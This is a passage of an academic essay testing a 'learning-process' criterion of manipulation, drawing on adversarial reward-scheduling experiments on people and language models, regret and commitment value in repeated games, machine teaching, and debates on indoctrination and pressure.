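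These results matter for the learning-process criterion because the rule about rewards stayed the same throughout, and a program's influence on a learner depended on how well its design fitted that learner's update rule.

Language models were easier to steer than people. In *Adversarial Testing in LLMs*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) applied the method of Dezfouli and colleagues to four models that are now several generations old. Each model played a space explorer choosing which of two planets to search for gold, and its prompt listed the results of its earlier trips. The adversary again had 25 rewards for each planet.

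| Model | Target choices without the adversary | Target choices with the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 30% | 68% |
| GPT-4 | 57% | 93% |
| Gemini-1.5 | 38% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 62% | 95% |

The three models that exceeded 90 percent were also the most rigid. Without an adversary, they explored briefly, settled on a planet soon after it gave a reward and rarely left, even after many failures. Zhang and colleagues found that people switched after a miss much more often. An adversary facing such a rigid learner has little to do after the first few trials, since it can use up the other planet's rewards with almost no risk that the learner will collect them.

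### The trust game

In another experiment, Dezfouli and colleagues used a ten-round game between an investor and a trustee. The investor starts each round with 20 units of money and chooses how much to send to the trustee. The experimenter triples that amount, and the trustee chooses how much of the tripled sum to return. If the investor sends all 20 units, the trustee receives 60. If the trustee then returns half, both players finish the round with 30.

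People played the investor and the adversary played the trustee, returning 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent each time. To get training data, the researchers first had 232 people play against a trustee that repaid at random. These people generally invested more after a larger repayment. To make money, the trustee therefore has to repay enough to attract investment while keeping as much as it can.

The researchers trained one adversary to earn as much as possible over the ten rounds, and 209 people played against it. The adversary repaid a lot at first, cut repayments sharply once people were investing, and repaid nothing in the last round. If someone invested very little early on, it returned up to 75 percent to encourage them. The adversary earned significantly more than the trustee that repaid at random. The language-model shaper that Garcia Segura and colleagues trained on the prisoner's dilemma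 behaved in much the same way, cooperating often at first and less later.

The other adversary played against 155 people and aimed to make the two players' total earnings as equal as possible. It was scored only at the end of the game, and a larger gap meant a lower score. Repaying a fair share each round would not have been enough. If an investor sends 10 of their 20 units, the trustee receives 30 and can return a third of that, which leaves both with 20. But if the investor sends only 4 units, they keep 16 and the trustee receives 12, so the investor finishes the round ahead even if the trustee returns nothing. The adversary therefore had to get people to invest more, which it did by repaying generously in the early rounds. The final gap was smaller than with either the random trustee or the profit-seeking one.

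Both adversaries used early repayments to change what people expected from later rounds. Under the learning-process criterion, either both are manipulative or neither is, although one took advantage of the trust it built and the other used that trust to share the gains. Dezfouli and colleagues say their method can be used for cooperation, despite the name "adversary".

The trust game did not require equal totals, so the trustee could change how much it paid as well as when. The game is therefore weaker evidence than the bandit task that timing alone can steer people. But it is closer to ordinary dealings, where a business can build a reputation for good service and then let the service slip.

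### The Choice Engineering Competition

Dan and Loewenstein had published their task to invite other researchers to compete at it. They wanted to know whether researchers could influence people more effectively with quantitative models, which predict the probability of each choice, than with general psychological principles. They called the first approach choice engineering and the second choice architecture.

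The competition had two tracks. In the static track, competitors submitted a schedule of rewards, fixed in advance and identical for everyone. In the dynamic track, they submitted a program that placed each reward based on the participant's choices so far. The organisers recruited 3,521 people on Mechanical Turk, assigned each person to one entry, and sent more people to the entries that were doing well. The results appeared in 2025.

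The most effective entry overall was a dynamic program called RaCaS, short for "Regularity as Carrot and Stick". Its designers describe it in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025). They entered two nearly identical versions, and the 262 people who encountered either one chose the target 69.8 percent of the time.

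RaCaS rewards choices of the target in a pattern that people can discover. At first every second choice of the target earns a reward, later every third, then every fourth and every fifth, before the gaps shorten again towards the end. The pattern stops if the participant tries the other option, and resumes only when the participant commits to the target again. The program places the other option's rewards mainly on trials where the target also has one, so a participant who follows the pattern collects the target's reward and never sees the other. It puts any left over in the final trials.

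The idea came from watching colleagues try the team's static schedules. According to *Behind RaCaS*, the team's own account, these testers kept saying they had worked out the logic. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues conclude that people value regularity for its own sake, and that models based only on learning from rewards may be incomplete.

A simpler explanation is that participants may have preferred the target because it was more rewarding, regardless of any pattern. On average, about three-quarters of the rewards that a participant found came from the target, and each choice of it yielded more than a choice of the other option. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues describe this as a vicious circle, in which people who rarely sample the other option find little there and then sample it even less. They also acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the pattern attracted people by being predictable,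 giving them a sense of control, or making the target seem less risky.

Following the pattern cost people money. Participants who were paired with RaCaS and chose the target 40 to 60 percent of the time found 28 rewards on average, compared with 24.6 for everyone else. The more strongly a participant favoured either option, the less they tended to earn. As a group, participants paired with RaCaS earned about as much as they would have by choosing at random, and participants earned more with most other entries. Part of the loss came at the end, when the program had to use up the other option's rewards and only people who were still trying both options found them.

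The competition's organisers drew a different lesson, concluding in *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein, 2025) that choice engineering was the most successful approach. Hebrew University's *Beyond intuition* (2025) adds that the best schedule was based on CATIE, a model of choice that combines average past payoffs with recent trends, inertia and exploration. This schedule outperformed those based on Q-learning and on intuition.

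These conclusions are compatible once the static and dynamic tracks are separated. RaCaS, a dynamic program based on a qualitative idea, outperformed every other entry in both tracks, so the CATIE schedule can only have been the best among the static entries. Even there, it did not always beat intuition by much. *Behind RaCaS* reports that the team's own static schedule, which used no quantitative model, produced about 64 percent target choices and did not differ significantly from the static winner.

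The competition therefore supports quantitative models for fixed schedules and a psychological idea for adaptive ones. The second result is less secure than it looks, because Dezfouli and colleagues' adversary reached 70 percent on the same task and for the same pay, using a fitted network and no theory about patterns. The two programs never competed on the same participants, but so far neither approach shows a clear advantage when a program can respond to each choice.

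### Did the adversaries change how people learn?

An adversary could succeed by feeding people misleading experience while their update rule stays the same, or by changing the rule so that they respond differently to the same event. In *Attractor Inversion* (2026), George, Iyer and colleagues looked for changes to the rule.

Dezfouli and colleagues used the bandit task in one of their three experiments and a go/no-go task in another. In the go/no-go task, people press a key when they see a common symbol, which appears on 90 percent of 350 trials, and hold back when they see a rare one. An adversary chose when the rare symbols appeared, but not how many there were, and tended to put them late in the session. People made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the symbols came at random. This task had no rewards to time, and fading attention might explain the extra errors just as well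 as learning does.

George and colleagues fitted networks with only four internal units to people's choices, which made them easier to interpret than the larger networks used to train adversaries. They then calculated each network's fixed points, which are the preferences it would settle on if the same event kept happening, such as choosing the left option and getting nothing.

In the bandit task, the fixed point for unrewarded choices of one option moved from −0.24 to +1.11 under the adversary. These numbers are log-odds, where 0 means indifference, so the shift is equivalent to going from a 44 percent to a 75 percent chance of making a given choice. The fixed points for rewarded choices showed no significant change. George and colleagues infer that adversaries act on specific parts of a person's choice dynamics and leave others alone. (In another abstract of the same work, George and colleagues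 write that adversaries reshape the "entire" landscape. The bandit results fit the narrower description better.)

If this is right, the adversary changed how people reacted to a missing reward as well as what they expected from each option. It would then have influenced their update rule, which is a stronger case for the learning-process criterion than misleading experience alone. But the adversary also changed people's reward histories, so that someone who chose the target and got nothing had usually had a run of rewards there shortly before. A network with four units might represent that difference in history as a difference in how people respond, even if each person's update rule had stayed the same. To rule this out, researchers could afterwards give the same sequence of rewards to people who had faced an adversary and people who hadn't, and see whether they still responded differently.

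George and colleagues also report that people differ in how easily they can be steered, and that their choice dynamics beforehand predict part of the difference. The 36 percent who resisted had been close to indifferent at the start. George and colleagues propose monitoring users of online services for unusual drift in the fixed points of their choice dynamics, as a sign that someone is timing rewards to steer them.

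### Small stakes, short tasks and online samples

Participants in the bandit experiments received 40 cents for taking part and a cent for each reward, so the gap between 28 rewards and 24.6 was worth about three and a half cents. With so little to lose, some people may have stayed with one option because exploring took more effort. People might search more carefully if a wrong choice cost them a week's wages.

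The tasks were also short, and the experiments ended with the last trial, so they can't show whether people would have kept their preference once the program stopped steering them, the way the café customer kept coming on Mondays after the pastries ended. All the participants came from one online platform, and the competition's organisers did not record their age or sex.

The experimenters also had far more control than anyone has in daily life. Their programs decided every reward, recorded every choice and had no competitors. Participants did not know that the rewards were arranged to steer them, which matters to definitions of manipulation that require covert influence. Outside the laboratory, attempts to influence choices have often had much weaker effects. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of nudges, which are small changes to how options are presented. The average effect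 was 0.04 standard deviations after correction for journals' tendency to publish positive results, compared with 1.16 for RaCaS. But most nudges change a choice once, while RaCaS could respond to each of a person's 100 choices. A shopping or gaming app that sets its own rewards and records every tap is closer to these experiments than a nudge such as a redesigned form is.

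## Telling influence on learning apart from ordinary incentives

The learning-process criterion depends on distinguishing changes to the rewards an agent gets from its options from changes to how it learns. But an agent that learns from reward also learns from the incentives it receives. When the café owner cuts the Monday price, her customer saves a dollar and also learns that Mondays are cheap. A Q-learner updates its estimate whenever it receives a reward, whatever the intent behind that reward. If all influence on learning is manipulative, then so is every wage, fine and discount that a learner notices, and the criterion can't separate manipulation from ordinary incentives.

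The opposite reading causes trouble too. In a repeated game, a shaper's moves help determine what the learner's options pay, so someone defending the shaper can describe everything it does as a change in incentives. A small game from Powers and Shoham, in *Learning against opponents with bounded memory*, illustrates the difficulty. Each cell gives the shaper's payoff and then the learner's:

| | Learner plays Left | Learner plays Right |
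|---|---|---|
| Shaper plays Up | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |
| Shaper plays Down | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |

Playing Down gives the shaper 1 more than playing Up, whatever the learner does. But if the shaper keeps playing Down, the learner will learn to play Left, and the shaper will get 2. If the shaper keeps playing Up, the learner will learn to play Right, and the shaper will get 3. Powers and Shoham call this teaching, though they named their algorithm for such games Manipulator. The learner also gains, getting 2 rather than 1, and its experience never misleads it, because the shaper continues to play Up.

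### Commitment value as a baseline

Research on repeated games against learning algorithms offers a way to distinguish influence on learning from ordinary incentives. It compares the payoff a shaper can get from its best fixed strategy with the payoff it can get by changing strategy over time. A shaper with a fixed strategy plays the same move, or the same random mix of moves, in every round. The learner's past experience is then an accurate guide to how well its options do, so it learns the best reply. The highest payoff the shaper can get this way is called the commitment value, or Stackelberg value.

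If the shaper can get more than the commitment value by switching strategies, the excess comes from a mismatch between what the learner has learned from experience and its options' current payoffs. The size of the excess measures how manipulable the learner is. In *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, Hartline (2026) calls an algorithm manipulable if, in some game, a shaper can keep its average payoff above the commitment value by an amount that doesn't shrink to zero as the game gets longer.

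The criterion's defenders can use this to answer the objection. The learner also learns from a fixed strategy, but the commitment value already includes whatever the shaper gains from this. Only gains above that value count as exploiting the update rule. A permanent discount on Mondays would produce no such gains, while the pastries would, because the owner profits from visits that continue after the pastries stop.

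### A game in which switching pays

*Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) gives a game in which the excess is large. The version below replaces one very small payoff in its table with 0.1. The shaper's payoff again comes first.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Down | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The shaper makes a profit only when it plays Down and the learner plays Right. To find the commitment value, suppose the shaper plays Up with a fixed probability p and the learner gives its best reply:

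| Probability of Up | Learner's best reply | Shaper's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1/2 | Middle | −2 |
| Between 1/2 and 10/11 | Right | 2 − 4p, which is below 0 |
| Above 10/11 | Left | 0 |

The commitment value is therefore 0, which the shaper can get by always playing Up. (At exactly 1/2, the learner is indifferent between Middle and Right. The usual convention assumes it picks the one that the shaper prefers, which also gives 0.)

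Now suppose the game lasts 1,000 rounds, and the learner always plays whichever action would have earned the most over the rounds so far. The shaper plays Up for the first 500 rounds and Down for the rest. The middle column shows what each of the learner's actions would have earned in total by the end of each phase.

| Rounds | Shaper plays | Totals for Left, Middle, Right | Learner plays | Shaper earns |
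|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–500 | Up | 50, −500, 0 | Left | 0 |
| 501–550 | Down | 0, −450, 0 | Left | 0 |
| 551–1,000 | Down | −450, 0, 0 | Right | 900 |

When the shaper switches to Down, Left starts losing 1 a round, and its lead of 50 is gone after 50 rounds. The learner then plays Right, which has the highest total. Middle would be the better choice, since it now yields 1 a round, but its total is so low after the first half that it catches up only as the game ends. The shaper earns 900 in all, or 0.9 a round, although the commitment value is 0 and the payoff table never changed. In the original version, the shaper's average approaches 1, because Left's lead is so small that the learner abandons it almost at once.

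This learner is simplified, but widely used algorithms behave in much the same way. For example, multiplicative weights chooses each action with a probability proportional to e^(η × total), where the total is what the action would have earned if played in every round so far, and η sets how strongly the algorithm favours actions with higher totals. Deng and colleagues proved their result for all mean-based learners, which rarely play an action once its total has fallen well behind another's. These learners change actions gradually, but in a long game this reduces the shaper's average payoff per round very little.

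### Regret and swap regret

The usual measure of a learning algorithm is its regret, which is how much more the learner would have earned by playing the best single action in every round, holding the other player's moves fixed. In the example, the learner gained 50 from Left in the first half, lost 50 just after the switch, and then earned nothing from Right, so its total was 0. Always playing Left would have earned −450, and always playing Middle or Right would have earned 0. The learner therefore has zero regret, even though the shaper exploited it for nearly half the game.

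Swap regret uses a more demanding comparison. For each action the learner played, we take only the rounds in which it played that action and calculate how much more it would have earned by switching to one other action in all of them. The learner played Right in 450 rounds and would have earned 1 more in each by playing Middle. No replacement would have improved on Left in the rounds where the learner played it. The learner's swap regret is therefore 450, or 0.45 a round.

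An algorithm is no-regret if its average regret per round shrinks to zero as the game gets longer, whatever the other player does. It is no-swap-regret if the same holds for its swap regret, which is a stronger requirement.

A no-swap-regret learner would have escaped the trap. As Hartline explains, such a learner tracks payoffs separately for each action it takes. When it first switched to Right, it would start a new record for the rounds in which it played Right. The shaper was playing Down in all those rounds, so Middle would soon have the best payoff in that record, and the learner would switch again. The shaper would then lose 2 a round while it kept playing Down.

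Deng and colleagues proved that no-swap-regret learners have this protection in every game of this kind. If the learner has no swap regret, Right is a best reply to the mix of moves the shaper used in the rounds where the learner played Right. The shaper could have got the same average payoff by committing to that mix, so its average over those rounds can't exceed the commitment value. The same reasoning applies to every other action, so the shaper's average over the whole game can't exceed the commitment value either. The reasoning fails in the Up–Down example because the learner played Right only against Down, and the best reply to Down is Middle.

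They also proved that a shaper can get almost its full commitment value from any no-regret learner, provided none of the learner's actions is redundant. The shaper cannot get more than that value if the two players' payoffs always add up to the same total, or if the learner has only two actions. With two actions, having no regret rules out swap regret.

The two-action result helps interpret the prisoner's dilemma experiments. Because defecting always yields 1 more than cooperating, a no-regret learner choosing a move each round would soon defect almost all the time. The language-model learner that Garcia Segura and colleagues studied kept cooperating, so its ordinary regret was nearly 1 per round. The learner in the Up–Down game met the no-regret standard, but the shaper still exploited it.

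Powers and Shoham point out, though, that a no-regret learner must defect against tit-for-tat, and so earns 1 a round when steady cooperation would earn it 3. Regret is calculated as if the other player's moves were fixed, so it doesn't account for how tit-for-tat would have responded to cooperation.

### Algorithms that resist exploitation

In *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games*, Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2025) call a learner non-manipulable if no shaper, whatever its payoffs, can earn more than its commitment value in the long run. For games in which two players each make one move per round and neither has private information, a learner is non-manipulable if and only if it has no swap regret.

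The amount of swap regret is a less reliable guide to the size of the excess. Multiplying all of a learner's payoffs by ten also multiplies its swap regret by ten, but doesn't change the shaper's payoffs. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues therefore measure how far the outcomes a shaper could bring about against the learner can lie from those possible against a no-swap-regret learner.

In auctions and poker, where players have private information or make several moves in sequence, swap regret has several competing definitions. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues introduced one, profile swap regret, that again matches non-manipulability exactly. Calculating it from the record of a finished game is computationally hard in general, but they found efficient algorithms that keep it low.

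*Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider, 2024) examines whether a learner should want this protection. In its model, the learner must choose an algorithm without knowing the shaper's payoffs, and the shaper then plays its best response. One algorithm dominates another if it does at least as well for the learner against every possible shaper and clearly better against some. An algorithm is Pareto-optimal if no other algorithm dominates it. In large classes of games, some other algorithm dominates multiplicative weights and its close relatives. No-swap-regret algorithms are Pareto-optimal, but so are infinitely many others, including manipulable ones. A learner with a good idea of which shaper it faces may do better with one of those others.

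Protection is harder when there are several learners. *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (Collina, Fullerton and colleagues, 2026) describes an online marketplace where each seller uses a pricing algorithm and the marketplace's owner tries to profit from all of them. Even if every seller's algorithm has no swap regret, the owner may be able to gain by changing its strategy over time. The sellers could prevent this by sharing secret random numbers and acting as a single learner, but competitors may not trust each other, and regulators often restrict what they can share. Collina and colleagues designed algorithms that protect the group without shared randomness, but these must compute a Nash equilibrium in every round. They also proved that any method combining this protection with low regret must solve a problem of comparable difficulty. Most experts believe such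 problems can't be solved efficiently in general.

The baseline is also less clear when there are several learners. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives an example with two no-regret learners in which the shaper earns less than its commitment value. That value assumes the learners reach a Nash equilibrium in response to the shaper, which no-regret learners may not do. Collina and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing the shaper's earnings with what it would earn by playing a fixed strategy against the same learners.

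### How hard it is to plan the best exploitation

Finding a profitable plan in the Up–Down game takes a few lines of arithmetic. In a larger game, each of the shaper's moves earns a payoff now and also changes the running totals that guide the learner's later moves, so the shaper has to plan how those totals will change over the whole game. Deng and colleagues described this planning problem in 2019 but left open how to solve it.

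Later work found that no efficient method can solve it in general unless P = NP. P = NP would mean that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve, which most computer scientists doubt but nobody has disproved. Assos, Dagan and Daskalakis (2024) studied learners that always play the action with the highest total, and showed only that no efficient method can guarantee a plan within a small fixed amount of the best possible total. *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners* (Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman, 2025) proved the much stronger result that, against multiplicative weights, no efficient planner can guarantee a result within some small constant *per round* of the best possible, even when the learner adapts very slowly. The proof turns a version of the travelling salesman problem into a game.

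Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners*, extended this result to mean-based learners in general, including cases where the shaper can randomise its moves. In their game, the shaper must "activate" an item before it can "harvest" a profit from it. If it activates two incompatible items, the learner may switch to an "alarm" action that gives the shaper nothing. Planning well therefore requires finding a large set of compatible items, which was already known to be hard even to approximate.

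These results offer learners little protection. They concern games built to be difficult, where the number of possible actions grows with the length of the game, and they rule out near-perfect exploitation but not profitable exploitation. Assos and colleagues note that researchers have found efficient strategies for auctions, contracts and persuasion. In one auction setting, a seller facing a mean-based buyer can capture almost everything the goods are worth to the buyer. The hardness results are more of a problem for anyone using the excess as a measure, because calculating how large an excess a given game allows may be impractical.

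A shaper may also lack the information it needs. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (2025) considers a shaper that knows only that the learner's payoffs match one of two tables. No strategy guarantees such a shaper even its commitment value against every no-regret learner. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023) describes a game in which an uninformed shaper can find its best fixed strategy fairly quickly against a no-swap-regret learner, but needs exponentially many rounds against a mean-based one. A mean-based learner responds slowly because old experience still influences its choices. A shaper that knows the learner's payoffs can exploit this slowness, but it delays a shaper that is still trying to discover them.

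### Steering learners with added rewards

A shaper in these games cannot alter the payoff table. Other researchers study a mediator who can, by paying learners on top of what the game pays. Huang, Thoma and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Steer Markovian Agents under Model Uncertainty*, use a stag hunt with these payoffs:

| | Other hunts | Other gathers |
|---|---|---|
| Hunt | 5 | 0 |
| Gather | 4 | 2 |

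If the other player hunts with probability p, hunting pays 5p on average and gathering pays 2 + 2p. Hunting is better only when p is above 2/3, so two learners that both start below this probability will move towards gathering and end up with 2 each. Suppose the mediator pays an extra 2 for hunting. Hunting is then better whenever p is above 0. Once both learners hunt more than two-thirds of the time, the mediator can stop paying, and the learners will continue towards 5 each.

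Huang and colleagues wanted a mediator that could do this without knowing the learners' update rule. They gave it a set of possible rules and trained it in simulation to choose payments based on the learners' past behaviour. The goal was to bring the learners close to the target behaviour (a small "steering gap") while paying out as little as possible (a low "steering cost").

*Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (2023) shows that a mediator with a fixed budget can't always steer learners to a target equilibrium, because they can stay at a worse one until the budget runs out and still have low enough regret to count as no-regret. If the budget can keep growing, however, the mediator can steer them to the target with an average payment per round that shrinks towards zero.

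As with ordinary incentives, the learners receive these payments and respond to what their options now pay. But a temporary payment works only because its effect on the learners outlasts it, as with the café owner's pastries. Comparing the mediator with one that uses a fixed payment doesn't settle whether it is influencing learning or just offering incentives. With no payment, both hunting and gathering are equilibria, so the mediator's commitment value depends on which one we assume the learners would reach. The temporary payments gain the mediator nothing extra if we assume hunting, but if we assume gathering, they do gain it something extra, and it counts as exploiting the learners even though it more than doubled their earnings.

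### Excess, harm and awareness

The excess measures what the shaper gains, which can be very different from what the learner loses. The learner in the Up–Down game earned nothing overall. It would also have earned nothing if the shaper had committed to playing Up half the time, and only 0.1 a round if the shaper had always played Up. In a more extreme example from Hartline, a learner can lose a tiny amount per round by choosing the wrong action while the shaper gains 1. *Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games* (Arunachaleswaran and colleagues) cites work on contracts in which both the learner and the shaper do better when the learner uses a manipulable algorithm.

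A learner can be worse off even when there is no excess. In Powers and Shoham's game, the shaper's best fixed strategy is to play Up just over a third of the time. The learner's best reply is still Right, so the shaper earns about 3.67 and the learner about 0.67. If the shaper had played Down, which earns it more in any single round whatever the learner does, the learner would have earned 1. Because the mixed strategy never changes, none of the shaper's gain counts as exploitation of the update rule.

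The measure also depends on what counts as a fixed strategy. Tit-for-tat follows one unchanging rule, but its moves vary with the other player's. In the prisoner's dilemma that Lu and colleagues used, a shaper restricted to a fixed mix of moves can earn no more than −2 from a learner that gives its best reply, while the harshest extortionate policy can earn close to −0.5. M-FOS earned −0.51 against a naive learner, so its excess is about 1.5 if only fixed mixes of moves count as fixed strategies, and roughly zero if unchanging rules count too. The narrower definition suits a learner that chooses moves one at a time. The naive learner chose whole policies, so the broader definition suits it better.

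Awareness and consent do not affect the calculation. If the shaper in the Up–Down game announced its schedule in advance, or if the learner's owner read the schedule and agreed to it, a learner that kept following past totals would still lose in the same way. Anyone who thinks manipulation has to be covert would need to add that as a separate condition.

Finally, the commitment value applies to long games in which the learner's payoffs stay the same. A single deception adds almost nothing to an average over thousands of rounds, even when one deception is enough, as it was for Iago with Othello. Because the payoff table represents what the learner wants, the measure also does not cover changes to those wants, as when Tom Sawyer changes what his friends want to do. Of the learning-process criterion's three targets, the excess captures the exploitation of an update rule, but it captures false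 beliefs only when they come from relying on out-of-date experience.

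## Teaching, pressure and benefit to the learner

Teaching changes what a pupil believes, and good teaching often also changes what the pupil enjoys and how they weigh evidence. It therefore meets the learning-process criterion, sometimes in all three ways at once, yet few people would call an ordinary physics lesson manipulative. So acting on how someone learns can't be enough to count as manipulation. A defender of the criterion could add a condition that excludes teaching, but it would have to distinguish teachers from manipulators who use the same means.

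### Teaching a cut-off with two examples

Machine teaching is a branch of computer science that studies how to choose training examples for a learner when the teacher already knows the right answer. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (2018) gives the example of a geologist who knows the correct boundary between two categories but can't transfer it directly to her student's mind, so she has to convey it through examples. If θ* is the correct boundary and A(D) is what the student concludes from a set of examples D, she needs to find a small D for which A(D) is close to θ*.

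Suppose the student is learning which rocks are worth mining, using a measurement between 0 and 1. Rocks above 0.3 are worth mining (positive) and rocks below it are not (negative). The student puts his cut-off midway between the highest negative rock and the lowest positive rock he has seen. The geologist shows him a negative rock at 0.29 and a positive one at 0.31, and he concludes:

(0.29 + 0.31) / 2 = 0.30

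*Distribution Matching for Machine Teaching* (2021) describes the same strategy of placing one example just to each side of the true cut-off. Two examples are enough because the teacher already knows the cut-off. A student who chose which rocks to ask about could halve the range of possible cut-offs with each question, and would need six questions to narrow it to 0.02. If the rocks arrived at random, he would need about 100 rocks.

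Now suppose a rival wants the student to overlook good rocks. The rival shows him the rocks at 0.29 and 0.99 and labels both correctly. The student concludes that the cut-off is 0.64 and will throw away every rock between 0.3 and 0.64.

The geologist and the rival both used true statements to influence the student's beliefs through the same channel, and they solved the same mathematical problem with different targets. The learning-process criterion therefore has to classify them the same way. *Machine Teaching for Bayesian Learners in the Exponential Family* (2013) notes that the teacher may be an adversary, in which case the theory of optimal teaching measures how much damage the adversary can do.

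An obvious way to separate them is that the geologist's lesson was true and the rival's was false. But the student will also learn the right cut-off from any other pair whose average is 0.3, which is the general rule that *One-shot Machine Teaching* (2022) gives for this kind of learner. Rocks at 0.01 and 0.59 would do:

| Rocks shown | Cut-off the student learns | Cut-offs that fit the examples |
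|---|---|---|
| 0.29 and 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.29 to 0.31 |
| 0.01 and 0.59 | 0.30 | 0.01 to 0.59 |
| 0.29 and 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.29 to 0.99 |

Any student who draws the line between the geologist's two examples will get within 0.01 of the truth, but the pair at 0.01 and 0.59 teaches the truth only to a student who draws the line halfway between them. This suggests a narrower criterion, under which influencing someone's learning is manipulative if it works through a peculiarity of their update rule rather than through the evidence. This criterion would fit the adversaries that Dezfouli and colleagues trained, which lost most of their effect on a learner with different habits.

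The narrower criterion still counts some ordinary teaching as manipulation. Children remember how many days each month has because the list rhymes, but the rhyme is not evidence that the numbers are right. A teacher who owned only the rocks at 0.01 and 0.59, and used them because she knew how her student would reason, would be teaching as well as she could with a poor collection.

### What separates teaching from indoctrination

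Philosophers of education have long debated a similar problem. Huttunen (2016), in *Habermas and the Problem of Indoctrination*, describes indoctrination as unethical influence in teaching, which gets ideas into a student's mind without her free and critical deliberation. Indoctrination is hard to recognise, and the usual proposals are to identify it by what the teacher teaches, how, with what aim, or with what result.

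Ranalli (2022), in *Indoctrination*, discusses a popular theory that defines indoctrination by its content, as teaching students to believe an ideology. Lessons on why democracy is just would then count as indoctrination. Restricting the theory to false or unjustified ideologies would avoid this result, but reasonable people disagree about which ones those are. The content of the rocks lesson is easier to judge, because 0.64 is wrong. But a lesson can be false without being manipulative, as when a chemistry teacher in 1890 taught that atoms are indivisible.

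Theories about method count teaching as indoctrination if it gets students to believe something without enabling them to evaluate it rationally. Ranalli's example is a class on the existence of God in which the instructors penalise students for questioning the lesson. He raises two difficulties for these theories. Some indoctrinators teach arguments for their doctrine and rebuttals to the standard objections, so their students can evaluate at least some criticisms. Also, all teachers have to get students to accept some principles of reasoning before the students can assess them.

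The rival's method is hard to fault on this basis. The student can see both rocks and the wide gap between them, but he can't see that the rival had a rock at 0.31 and left it in the drawer. If he knew, he would probably wonder why.

This suggests that the teacher's aim matters. *The Limits of Indoctrination Talk* (Blog of the APA, 2026) says that one way to tell indoctrination from education is whether a teacher instils beliefs "with no regard for argument or evidence". The rival wants the student to believe in a false cut-off, and knows it is false. If she had owned only the rocks at 0.29 and 0.99, and had shown them in good faith, the student would have learned the same falsehood, but most people would call that a mistake. *Another Look At Indoctrination* (Casement, 1983), however, argues that indoctrination does not require an intention to indoctrinate, and criticises the debate over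 method, content and intention for neglecting the learner's experience.

Outcome theories define indoctrination by its effect on the learner. According to the philosopher Harvey Siegel, Eamonn Callan and Dylan Arena hold that indoctrination is teaching that produces closed-minded belief. Ranalli's view is similar, but the outcome that matters is dogmatism, a disposition to ignore or dismiss relevant challenges.

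By this standard, the rival has not indoctrinated her student. Suppose somebody later shows him a rock at 0.45 that is worth mining. He expected it to be worthless, so he moves his cut-off to 0.37, the midpoint of 0.29 and 0.45. This one example removes most of his error. To indoctrinate him, the rival would also have to stop him from learning from later rocks, perhaps by convincing him that anyone who disagrees with her is a fraud.

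Outcome theories therefore count only influence on the update rule that makes the learner less responsive to challenges. A similar criterion for manipulation would be close to Raz's idea of perverting how a person reaches decisions, and it would not count most teaching as manipulative. But it would also exclude the rival, who seems clearly manipulative, and it would sometimes include good teachers. Ranalli points out that a student who learns that the Earth is round may afterwards dismiss every flat-earth argument without hearing it, and that this may be harmless, since presenting the question as a serious debate would mislead the student.

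None of these tests distinguishes the geologist from the rival based only on how each acts on the student. The difference is that the rival chose her examples so that the student's own rule would lead him away from what she knew to be true. This also makes her conduct close to what is described in the accounts that treat manipulation as trickery.

### Pressure that works through costs

The criterion also seems to miss a large class of manipulation. Nagging, peer pressure and emotional blackmail work by making a choice worse for the person who makes it. Suppose Tonya can spend a holiday with her friends, worth 10 to her, or with Irving, worth 7. Irving makes it clear that he will sulk for weeks if she goes with her friends, which would reduce the value of that holiday to 5, so she goes with him. She is right about how he would behave, and she still wants what she wanted before. Irving has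 in effect threatened her with a fine, yet the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists this tactic as a typical form of manipulation.

Several philosophers have treated such pressure as a mark of manipulation. The encyclopedia describes a case from Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King's 1986 work on medical consent. A doctor makes clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient is not convinced that taking it is best, but he agrees because refusing would be awkward and he wants a good relationship with the doctor. Faden and her co-authors place this pressure between persuasion and coercion, and call it manipulation.

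Joel Feinberg put manipulation on a spectrum of force from compulsion, through coercion, down to simple requests. Michael Kligman and Charles Culver hold that influence becomes manipulative when someone stops trying in good faith to convince another person and deliberately uses pressure to engineer their assent. They call the influence coercion when the incentive is so strong that nobody could reasonably expect a rational person to resist it.

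Most of these philosophers claim only that some manipulation is pressure. Even that is a problem for the criterion if it is meant to cover all manipulation, as the earlier example of the man who got himself admitted to an overburdened clinic suggested.

Cohen (2025, *An Elusive Concept*) doubts that a scale of pressure can define manipulation. Suppose a gang member threatens to beat you up unless you hand over your shoes. On another day, a rich man who enjoys toying with people offers you a million dollars for them. The offer may well be harder to refuse than the threat, but people normally regard the threat as coercive and the offer as manipulative. This counts against Feinberg's spectrum, but it doesn't support the learning-process criterion, because the rich man, like the gang member, changes only the payoffs of your options.

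A defender of the criterion could reply that emotional blackmail does more than make refusal unpleasant. The encyclopedia compares Irving's threat with a scene in which Iago drops a handkerchief where it will make Othello suspicious. Iago changes Othello's surroundings, and Irving's threat seems to tamper with Tonya's psychology at least as directly. Pressure can also teach. A parent who buys a phone to stop a teenager's nagging gets relief, and so may give in sooner next time. The criterion covers that lasting effect, but the nagging seems manipulative the first time it works, before the parent has learned to give in.

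### Whether pressure works through weakness of will

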